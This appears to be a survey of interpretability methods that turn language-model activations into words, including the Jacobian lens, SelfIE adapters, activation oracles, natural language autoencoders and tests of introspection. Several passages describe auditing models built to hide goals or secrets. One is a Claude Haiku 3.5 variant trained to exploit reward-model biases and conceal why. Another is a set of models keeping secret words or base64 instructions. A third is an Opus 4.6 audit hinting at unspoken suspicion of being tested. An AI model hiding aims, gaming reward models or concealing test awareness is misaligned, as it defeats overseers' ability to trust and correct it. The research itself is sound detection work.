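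Belrose and colleagues (2023) developed the tuned lens to correct for this drift. It translates each layer's activation before applying the unembedding matrix:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the constants b_ℓ until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This requires text but no labels, because the model's own predictions are the targets. In the tiny model, A_ℓ could learn to swap the two numbers.

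The drawback is that training rewards the tuned lens for predicting the model's answer, even if the layer hasn't computed it yet. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A layer that represents the spider, but not yet the number of its legs, already contains enough information to predict "8". The tuned lens can therefore output "8" without revealing the spider. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that it tends to skip intermediate steps in this way and considered it less useful than the logit lens for studying them.

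### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures the translation instead of training it. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final activation changes when one number in the earlier activation changes slightly. The researchers calculated these tables for 1,000 ordinary prompts and averaged them:

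J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The average covers every position t in a prompt and every position t′ from there onwards, so it includes effects on words that the model might produce much later. In the tiny model, raising the first number in the middle layer raises the second number at the end, and vice versa. The lens therefore recovers "spider":

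J = [0, 1; 1, 0], and J × (1, 2) = (2, 1).

In a real model, the sensitivities vary from prompt to prompt. A direction for spiders might make "8" more likely after a question about legs and "silk" more likely after a question about webs. Averaging across prompts weakens these specific effects but keeps the general tendency to make the model say "spider". The resulting list of words therefore shows what the model could put into words given a suitable prompt, and *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against reading it as a prediction of the next token.

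The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, and the two lenses agree closely in the last few layers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared them on another model, Minerva-7B, and found that they disagreed mainly in the first third of the network, though it used few prompts. Gurnee and colleagues still found the logit lens quite useful in practice. But in a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that rated its answers, and to hide this aim, the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" on ordinary prompts, while the logit lens showed neither.

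### Which representations the model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the activation's component for soccer with one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

The lens is defined by its effect on words, so some link between it and the model's answers was certain. As a harder test, the researchers examined whether the rest of the network's information about a concept could control the answer equally well. They first built representations of concepts without the lens, for example by recording the activation after "Tell me about" followed by a concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each representation into a sum of a few J-lens directions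 and a remainder. The sum accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance.

They also tested representations of the unspoken middle step in two-step questions like the one about the spider's legs. The J-lens directions accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance in these representations.

| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the five likeliest answers | New answer ranked first on two-step questions |
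|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the words themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-lens part of the concept's representation | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder contains most of the variance but has little effect on the model's output. Holding the J-lens part fixed removes most of that small effect, so the remainder seems to act largely by changing the J-lens part in later layers.

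The results for two-step questions are more surprising than those for naming, because nobody asked the model to say the middle step. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. The direction for "spider" might already include some of the direction for "8", so the researchers compared swapping the middle steps with swapping the answers. They found that swapping the middle steps had its effect in earlier layers.

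The model also uses information that researchers can't control through the lens. In another experiment, they gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens direction for Spanish with the one for French. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

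Whether information appears in the lens can also depend on the task. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but the lens showed numbers only when the researchers asked how long a line was. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model puts information into a form the lens can read when it has to report the information or use it flexibly, and often handles routine processing without doing so.

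According to their measurements, about 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations. The directions carry recognisable content only between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the network. After that, the readings mostly match the next token.

The paper compares this arrangement to global workspace theory, a neuroscience account in which many specialised processes run unconsciously and the brain broadcasts a few selected contents to all of them. It cites as evidence of broadcasting that a single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, rising to 101 when applied at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens before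 the swap. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences, and they note that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that the theory describes in the brain.

The mathematics of the lens can explain some of the results without this comparison. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours directions whose effects grow through the network and remain consistent across positions. They don't say whether these directions form a workspace. Their result suggests that the lens could miss information that the model uses differently each time, since those effects would tend to cancel when averaged. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the lens as an average over expected future outputs and trace its readings to a few concepts that the model may express soon.

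The J-lens is also limited to one direction for each token, so "prompt injection", a type of attack on language models, appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails there.

### Inserting an activation into a prompt

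The model can write whole sentences, so researchers can get a fuller description by using all of its layers as the reader. Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced a method of this kind called SelfIE. It works as follows:

1. The researcher runs the model on some text and records an activation h.
2. She writes a second prompt that asks for the meaning of a placeholder and begins the answer with "The meaning of", the placeholder, and "is".
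3. She replaces the placeholder's usual input vector with αh, where the number α sets the scale.
4. The model continues the sentence.

Patchscopes, a framework by Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), includes many such methods as special cases, among them the logit lens and the tuned lens. The researcher chooses which activation to copy, how to transform it, which prompt to insert it into, and where.

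SelfIE's descriptions depend heavily on the scale α. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sparse-autoencoder feature for code that responds to events such as mouse clicks. At a scale of 1, the model described the feature as "a small hill or mound of earth". At 2, it described the feature as a device that detects and reports events, and at 3, as a formal meeting. Kharlapenko and colleagues had earlier found that most vectors produce accurate descriptions only within a narrow range of scales, which differs from vector to vector. Outside that range the model still writes fluent and confident answers, so a reader can't tell from the wording that they are wrong.

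The scale probably matters because each layer adds its own numbers to the residual stream. If a researcher inserts (1, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 5), the sum is (1, 5), which points mostly in the direction the layer added. If she inserts (50, 0) instead, the sum is (50, 5), which points almost the same way as the inserted vector. The prompt and the model's usual processing can therefore overwhelm a vector inserted at a low scale, while the layers can barely process one inserted at a high scale.

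### An adapter with one parameter more than the model's width

Instead of choosing α by hand for each vector, Pepper and colleagues trained a small adapter:

f(h) = αh + b.

α is a single number, and b is a list of numbers as long as the activation. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the adapter has 4,097 parameters. The language model stays frozen. For each training example, the researchers insert f(h) at the placeholder and adjust α and b to make the model more likely to continue with a known description.

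Some examples were sparse autoencoder directions paired with descriptions from automated feature naming. The others came from 49,637 Wikipedia topics. For each topic, the researchers recorded the activation after "Tell me about [topic]", subtracted the average over all topics, and paired the result with descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To test the adapter on new topics, Pepper and colleagues used each generated description as a search query among all the topics. The correct topic came first 79 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent without training. The paper's headline figure of 94 per cent comes from a much larger adapter, which replaces α with a full matrix and has 16.8 million parameters. However, this adapter overfitted on autoencoder features, where its error was far lower on the training examples than on new ones.

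Pepper and colleagues also claim that the adapter's descriptions are better than the labels it learned from. In their main test, a language model writes short conversations that fit a description, and the researchers count how many activate the feature. With Llama 3.3 70B, the adapter scored 70 per cent and the original labels 50 per cent. With the 8B model, the scores were 59 and 51 per cent on features from the same developer, Goodfire.

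Part of this advantage comes from having more varied descriptions. Each method had six attempts per feature, and only the best one counted. The adapter wrote its descriptions at six different scales, while the original label was the same in all six attempts. Replacing five of the repeated labels with paraphrases raised the labels' score with the 8B model from 51 to 56 per cent, which closed more than half the gap. The advantage is also limited to generating new examples. In the usual test of feature descriptions, where a language model predicts which existing passages activate a feature, the best adapter only tied with the original labels.

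An adapter can produce better labels than the ones it was trained on because automated labels contain many errors, and an adapter with so few parameters can't memorise them. For example, the feature for event-handling code shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with 50 other features, and conversations based on that label activated the feature 2 per cent of the time. An adapter of intermediate size, with about 135,000 parameters, described it as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", which scored 100 per cent on the same measure.

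The list b, which is the same for every activation, accounts for about 85 per cent of the improvement in training. When Pepper and colleagues inserted b alone, an adapter trained on Wikipedia topics produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". An adapter can therefore produce a specific and plausible description when there is no activation to describe.

In another experiment, the researchers trained an adapter on labels written entirely in capitals. All its descriptions were in capitals at the lowest scale, but only 1.4 per cent were at the highest. The descriptions were most accurate at a scale in between. This suggests that b mainly supplies the form of the answer, h supplies its content, and the scale sets the balance between them.

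Pepper and colleagues also looked for intermediate reasoning steps that the model left out of its answers. One prompt asked for the country where the author of *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair* was born. The model answered "Chile" without mentioning Pablo Neruda, but some of the descriptions of its activations named him. With the adapter, the descriptions included the missing name for 91 per cent of 500 such prompts, compared with 56 per cent for untrained SelfIE.

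These figures overstate how well both methods work, because a prompt counted as a success if even one of about 6,400 descriptions was correct. On prompts where both methods succeeded, the name appeared in only 4.3 per cent of the adapter's descriptions and 0.4 per cent of SelfIE's, so someone who didn't already know the answer would have had trouble picking it out. Unlike the exchange of "spider" for "ant", the test also doesn't show that the model used the name to reach its answer.

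### What still comes from outside

A lens still needs the external table that matches output numbers to text. If someone shuffled that table, both the lens and the model would print the wrong words. The lens therefore requires no key beyond the one every user of the model already relies on.

Someone without the table might still be able to recover that key. They could have the model generate long sequences of token numbers and treat them as a substitution cipher with tens of thousands of symbols, but they would need to know the language of the text.

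Anyone who reads the lens's output has to interpret it. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" alongside the Chinese answer. A reader also has to decide which tokens count as a concept. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which applies the J-lens to several openly available models, searches for a name by looking for the first token of each of its main words, and ignores words such as "University".

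The adapter's labels bring in more outside information, since people or other language models had already interpreted the training vectors. But they supply less of the key than a probe's labels do. If someone swapped the labels for spiders and ants, a probe would learn the swap, but an αh + b adapter couldn't without disturbing its other descriptions, because it applies the same scaling and offset to every vector. If someone shuffled all the labels at random, the adapter could learn little more than what a typical label looks like. Its success on new topics is therefore good evidence that the frozen model is mostly responsible for matching a particular vector to words.

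The labels still affect what kind of content the adapter describes. Adapters trained on autoencoder features ranked the correct Wikipedia topic first less than 9 per cent of the time. Pepper and colleagues found that these adapters often described the current word instead of the unspoken middle step, probably because many autoencoder features stand for particular words.

All these methods also need a person to start the reading. In ordinary use, a model doesn't apply its unembedding matrix to its middle layers or insert its own activations into a question about their meaning. SelfIE comes closest to self-interpretation, because the same model produces the activation and describes it. But the activation comes from an earlier run, and the model receives it only because a researcher inserts it.

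## Training a model to describe its own activations

An adapter only changes how an activation enters a frozen language model, but researchers can also retrain the model itself to read activations. The retrained model, called a *verbalizer*, takes an activation as input and describes it in words. Most of this training pairs activations with text, so it can supply part of the decoding key. The training also gives the verbalizer more ways to produce a plausible description without relying on the activation.

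### Questions with known answers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer any question about an activation, building on earlier work by Pan and colleagues. Each oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model whose activations it will read. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run the target on some text and record activations from one layer.
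2. They give the oracle a prompt with one placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?"
3. At each placeholder, they add the recorded activation v to the oracle's own early activation h, after giving v the same length as h:

h′ = h + |h| v / |v|.

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so an activation of (0, 20) shrinks to (0, 5), and adding it to h gives (3, 9). An activation of (0, 40) would give the same sum, so this method, unlike SelfIE, doesn't require searching for a suitable scale for each vector.

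The training set contained about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, taken from seven existing datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received. This last kind needs no human labels, but it needs a record of which text produced which activation.

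Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had designed to hide information. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, Llama 3.3 70B followed a concealed instruction given in base64, and the oracle scored 59 per cent against 52. The oracle also beat the earlier internal methods at identifying the user's gender from models that used this information but denied having it.

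The fourth test used models trained to give bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the activations of the original and retrained models. It scored about 2 out of 5, which corresponds to identifying the subject of the bad advice. An existing method scored the same.

The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, so they could not have learned any retrained model's secret during training. This is good evidence that an oracle can extract information that nobody labelled. But the oracles often guess wrong and don't indicate when they are unsure. Someone who didn't already know the secret word could not trust a method that is right a fifth of the time. Having the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is" also worked well, and the oracles beat such methods on only two of the three secret-keeping tests.

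### Does a model explain itself better than others do?

If a model's own weights help it read its activations, it should learn to explain them better than another model would. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this the privileged access hypothesis in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Barez and colleagues list it among the core hypotheses of their field.

Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe directions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The training examples were sparse-autoencoder features with descriptions from a public database. Models whose activations had a different number of dimensions from Llama's also learned a matrix that converted Llama's vectors to their size. The table gives two kinds of score out of 100. For new features, a language model judged how well each description matched the one in the database. For whole activations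 and for differences between two activations, the score measures how well the description predicts where the vector is active in a text.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, matrix random at the start | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
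| Llama 3.1 70B, matrix trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, best of five scales | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The target model explained its own activations much better than Qwen3 8B or the far larger Llama 3.1 70B did. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model from the same family, did as well as the target. The 70B model's score for whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers first trained its matrix to align its activations with the target's on ordinary text.

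Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reply in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the advantage follows from the architecture, because a model processes its own activations in its own representational space, whereas a different model has to translate them. They therefore see no evidence here of introspection in the psychological sense. The table supports them, because the scores rise with the explainer's similarity to the target, a correlation that Li, Guo and colleagues themselves report. If someone re-encoded the target's activations before giving them back to it, the target would presumably have to learn a translation too.

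A model needs fewer labelled examples, and so a smaller decoding key, to describe its own activations in English than another model does, because its weights already work with those activations. When both models were trained to describe Llama 3.1 8B's features using only 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama reached 71 to 80 per cent of its final scores on new features, while Qwen3 8B reached 24 to 35 per cent of its own, lower final scores.

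Li, Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict the results of experiments on Qwen3 8B. In one task, they replaced some of Qwen3 8B's activations for "Paris is the capital of" with activations from the same sentence about Rome, and the models had to predict whether and how its answer would change. After training, Qwen3 8B predicted the exact result 64 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. In the other task, the models had to predict how Qwen3 8B would answer a multiple-choice question without a hint such as "Hint: A". Qwen3 8B scored 83 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B scored 58 per cent. Without training, Qwen3 8B scored 5 per cent on the first task and 9 per cent on the second.

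A shared representational space can't directly explain the result for hints, because that task involves only text, with no activation to translate. A likelier explanation is that a retrained copy of Qwen3 8B can still predict what the original would answer, since it has nearly the same weights. Singh and colleagues make this point about other studies in which models predict their own behaviour.

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

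All these verbalizers learned from known answers, which researchers can obtain for only some of what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the known answers with a test of reconstruction. Their method, developed at Anthropic, resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its intermediate code is a piece of text instead of a list of feature strengths. It has two parts:

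- The verbalizer, AV, is a copy of the target. It receives an activation h in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z of at most about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor, AR, is a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced h, with a small trained layer on top. It receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild h.

Training changes both parts to make the average squared error as small as possible:

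L = E‖h − AR(z)‖², where AV writes z after receiving h.

Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring its output closer to h. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning, which makes successful outputs more likely. For the openly available models in the study, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favours those from which the reconstructor reproduces h most accurately.

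The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average left a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions left 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

A copy of the target model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5, which saw the passage but not the activation, then wrote a short summary of the features a language model would use to predict what came next. They trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor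 to produce the activation from the summary.

The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 without further summaries. The explanations also became more informative on five tests where the researchers could predict what an activation should contain, although some gains were small. On a classification test, the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 per cent.

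### Where the words get their meaning

Natural language autoencoders provide a direct test of the argument that a code cannot state its own decoding rule, because nothing in the loss requires the explanation to mean anything. Let π be a reversible change to the text, such as swapping "Russian" and "Korean" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer applies π and the reconstructor undoes it, the error stays the same:

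‖h − AR(π⁻¹(π(z)))‖² = ‖h − AR(z)‖².

An activation that represents the Russian language would then get an explanation about Korean, and the reconstruction would be just as good. A more drastic π could turn every explanation into random-looking characters. The two parts would have changed together, like the middle layer of the shopping network and the weights applied to it.

In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text even though the FVE rose. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both started as copies of a language model fluent in English, but this did not guarantee that they would use English words with their ordinary meanings, because reconstruction required only that the two parts use words in the same way.

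The warm start supplied the missing convention by pairing the activations from each passage with Claude's English summary of it. The summaries are therefore a decoding key from outside the target. They also influenced the style, since the finished verbalizers still write short paragraphs with topic headings, as Claude did. During reinforcement learning, a penalty based on how much two probability distributions differ also helped keep the text readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

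However, reconstruction improved greatly after training on the summaries ended, so the key did not have to cover everything. The warm start may work like the two labels in the ring of four acquaintances, by giving some words a fixed use so that later training can extend the code without inventing a new one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether later training had added a private code to the explanations. They paraphrased the explanations, reordered their points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. If the code had depended on exact wording, the FVE would have fallen much further. The test could still miss a consistent swap of "Russian" and "Korean", because a good paraphrase would preserve it.

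Steering can reveal such a swap, as it can with a probe's swapped labels. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and made matching changes to related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When they added it with enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house".

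The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on this model. Still, the word "mouse" pushed the model towards mice, which would not have happened if the verbalizer and the reconstructor had privately swapped the words for the two animals.

### How much an explanation can hold

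An explanation of 500 tokens can't describe every possible activation exactly. Llama 3.1 8B has activations of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. If the model stores each number in 16 bits, the two capacities are

explanation: 500 × log₂ 128,256 ≈ 8,480 bits

activation: 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits.

The activation can hold almost eight times as many bits as the explanation. Many possible activations must therefore share an explanation, and no reconstructor could distinguish them using only the text.

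Real activations need fewer bits because a text determines each of them. A 500-token text from this vocabulary contains at most 8,480 bits, so the activation it produces can't contain more than 8,480 bits of information about the text. For a 2,000-token text, the limit is about 33,900 bits.

For short texts, the verbalizer could copy the original text into its explanation, and the reconstructor, which starts with the target's own early layers, could recompute the activation from that copy. The reconstruction would be excellent, but the explanation would contain nothing beyond the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that explanations sometimes quote the input. The longest training texts cannot be copied in full because they exceed the length limit on explanations.

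An approximate reconstruction needs much less capacity. In the simple case where the 4,096 numbers are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, information theory implies that a description with b bits per number must leave at least 2^(−2b) of the variance unexplained. Using all 8,480 bits gives about 2.07 bits per number, so the FVE can be at most about 0.94.

Readable English uses only part of that capacity. At 1.5 bits per letter and roughly four letters per token, 500 tokens carry about 3,000 bits, or 0.73 bits per number, which limits the FVE in this simple case to about 0.64. The limit should be higher for real activations because they have regularities that make them easier to compress. The reported scores of 0.6 to 0.8, which come from other models, therefore don't imply that the explanations contain a hidden code.

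### Explanations in audits

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the autoencoder's explanations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

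The explanations also suggested that the model sometimes suspected a test when its output didn't mention one. The researchers sampled 50 explanations from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them referred to an evaluation. More than 5 per cent of transcripts counted on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's output never expressed suspicion. The measure fell or stayed level when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Nobody can check it against what the model believed, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare conditions.

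A more controlled audit used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. It behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and concealed the reason. An auditing agent, itself a language model, had to find the cause.

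Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without any access to the training data. Typically, a successful agent asked for a recipe and then found explanations that linked the chocolate in it to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When agents could search only the early training documents, they found the fictional study almost immediately, and the explanations did not help further. The explanations also did not help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours, and explanations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not mention reward models.

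Many details in the explanations are false. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

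The loss allows such errors because a false detail can still help the reconstructor if it belongs to the right subject. Naming the wrong Korean source may produce an activation closer to the target than naming none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false but relevant claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting unrelated ones, and that deleting true claims increased it most. These differences were too noisy to verify individual claims. The test also covered only claims about the input text, which a reader can check, and not claims about what the model was thinking.

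### Whose knowledge does a verbalizer report?

In the Haiku audit, the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. The activation may have encoded the idea of reward-model bias, or it may have encoded only a recipe with chocolate, which prompted the verbalizer to recall the idea from its own weights. The difference may not matter to an auditor, because the knowledge came from the audited model either way, but the verbalizer would be reading the idea from the activation only in the first case.

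Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained with Pan and colleagues' method. They began with a common benchmark in which the verbalizer might receive activations from a text that mentions the United States and have to name the country's currency. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, but no activations.

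With Llama 3.1 8B, the control and the trained verbalizer both answered 64 per cent of questions correctly on average, while Patchscopes answered 38 per cent correctly. With Ministral 8B, the control scored 68 per cent and the trained verbalizer 61. A high score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer has learned anything about the target beyond its input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise expect a language model with the full input to do well on their five tests, which they use only to compare autoencoders with one another.

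Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues next trained the target on biographies of made-up people, giving it facts that the verbalizer lacked. When the facts matched stereotypes about the people's names, the trained verbalizer identified the country of origin 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3 per cent, and the verbalizer's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned. The verbalizer scored zero when both the names and the attributes were invented.

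They then trained the verbalizer on invented biographies too. Averaged over six attributes, it answered about 24 per cent of questions correctly when the target also knew the biographies. When the target had never seen them, the figure was about 27 per cent. The target's knowledge made no visible difference, so the activations seem to have told the verbalizer whom the question was about, and its own memory or guesswork supplied the answer. (Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guesses would often have been right.)

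Karvonen and colleagues obtained a somewhat better result with their own version of the shuffled biographies. Their oracles had more varied training and had never seen the biographies. They answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly on the openly available models, compared with 5 per cent for untrained reading, and 35 per cent on Claude Haiku 3.5. Because shuffling removes the help from stereotypes, the improvement suggests that some of the target's knowledge reached the oracles through the activations. Most of it did not, since the openly available targets answered over 80 per cent of such questions correctly when asked directly.

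Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues worked only with models of about eight billion parameters and did not test activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. They propose a test that would also suit those methods. It uses questions that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently, and checks whether the target's activations change the verbalizer's answer.

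## Whether models detect and report their own internal states

Verbalizers describe activations that a researcher has recorded and inserted. Several groups have instead asked language models about their own states, often while those states are active. The answers are hard to interpret because a model can produce similar sentences whether it is using a state, reporting what the state is about, or representing the state as its own.

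When a language model reads a film review and answers "positive", it uses an activation that represents the review's sentiment, and its answer expresses that sentiment. Singh and colleagues point out that nobody considers this introspection, because the answer is about the review. To represent the activation as its own state, the model would need another state with content such as "I am treating this review as positive".

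Singh and colleagues compare this with reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program can add 1 to a variable called `total`. A reflective program can also detect that it has a variable called `total` that holds a whole number, and use this information to determine its next step. Every transformer computes with its activations, but that alone doesn't make it reflective.

Correct reports don't settle whether a model can interpret its own internal states. Suppose that tampering with an activation vector usually increases its length. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length passes a threshold would often be right, even though it checks nothing else.

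Singh and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a test of introspection:

- *Privileged access*: the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain.
- *Second-order computation*: the report must come from a representation that is itself about another of the model's representations.

Privileged access matters more to the question of decoding keys, because a model may be able to work out the right answer from its input without reading its own state.

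### Labels computed from a model's own activations

Singh and colleagues describe and repeat an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in which a model predicts labels that researchers computed from its activations:

1. The researchers record the model's activations for short sentences, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Some of the sentences describe moral violations.
2. They choose a direction in activation space. It is either the direction of a linear probe trained to detect violations, or a principal component, a direction along which the activations vary a lot.
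3. They sort the sentences into two groups by their position along that direction, and the group is the label.
4. They show the model labelled sentences in a prompt and ask it to label a new one.

Llama 3.1 8B was shown example sentences labelled according to its own activations along a particular direction, and it then labelled new sentences considerably better than chance. Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence of introspection. But if the direction separates moral from immoral sentences, the model can learn that pattern from the examples without monitoring its activations.

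To remove the pattern, Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The resulting direction was arbitrary but still well defined, so a model that could read its own position along it could in principle have predicted every label. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. For the principal components, the researchers trained probes on only the input vectors, averaged over the sentence before any layer had processed them. These probes matched or beat the model.

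A test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) has the same weakness. The prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France. The model must then predict how prominent the false answer is in its own activations, which the researchers had measured with Patchscopes and divided into three levels. Llama 3 70B was right 54 per cent of the time. A probe given only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome", not the full prompt, was right 55 per cent of the time. For Gemma 3 27B the figures were 42 and 50 per cent.

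An input-only probe shows that a task can be solved without reading activations, but not that the model solved it that way. The failure on arbitrary directions is also weaker evidence that models can't report their internal states than it seems, since a person probably couldn't report the activity of a random mixture of her neurons. Still, the labelled sentences in the prompt were a decoding key, and even with that help the models did not learn to read the direction. Singh and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the moral-label test and its control with a version of Qwen 2.5 7B whose prompts can hold enough examples. The earlier prompts held at most about 500, which may have been too few because an activation contains far more numbers than that.

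### Reporting preferences and predicting choices

Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it did so more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. The first model seems to have used information that its behaviour alone didn't reveal. But it may have done so by simulation. A model asked whether its reply to a question would start with a vowel can compute the reply and check the first letter without representing its own state. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. In another study it cites, models' judgements about sentences, such as whether they were grammatical, tracked the models' own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

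The most carefully controlled positive result, according to Singh and colleagues, is an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025). They invented 100 characters who choose between things such as condos or refrigerators, and gave each character random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices that followed these weights, but never showed the models the weights. In a separate conversation, the models then had to state how heavily they weighted each attribute when choosing for a character.

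| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights with those the choices followed | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights with those the choices followed | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights. Models without the training on choices could not guess the weights (the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result. The models also could not have read the weights off their earlier choices, which were not in the conversation. The numbers must have come from inside the network, and no one had given the models examples pairing an internal state with a number.

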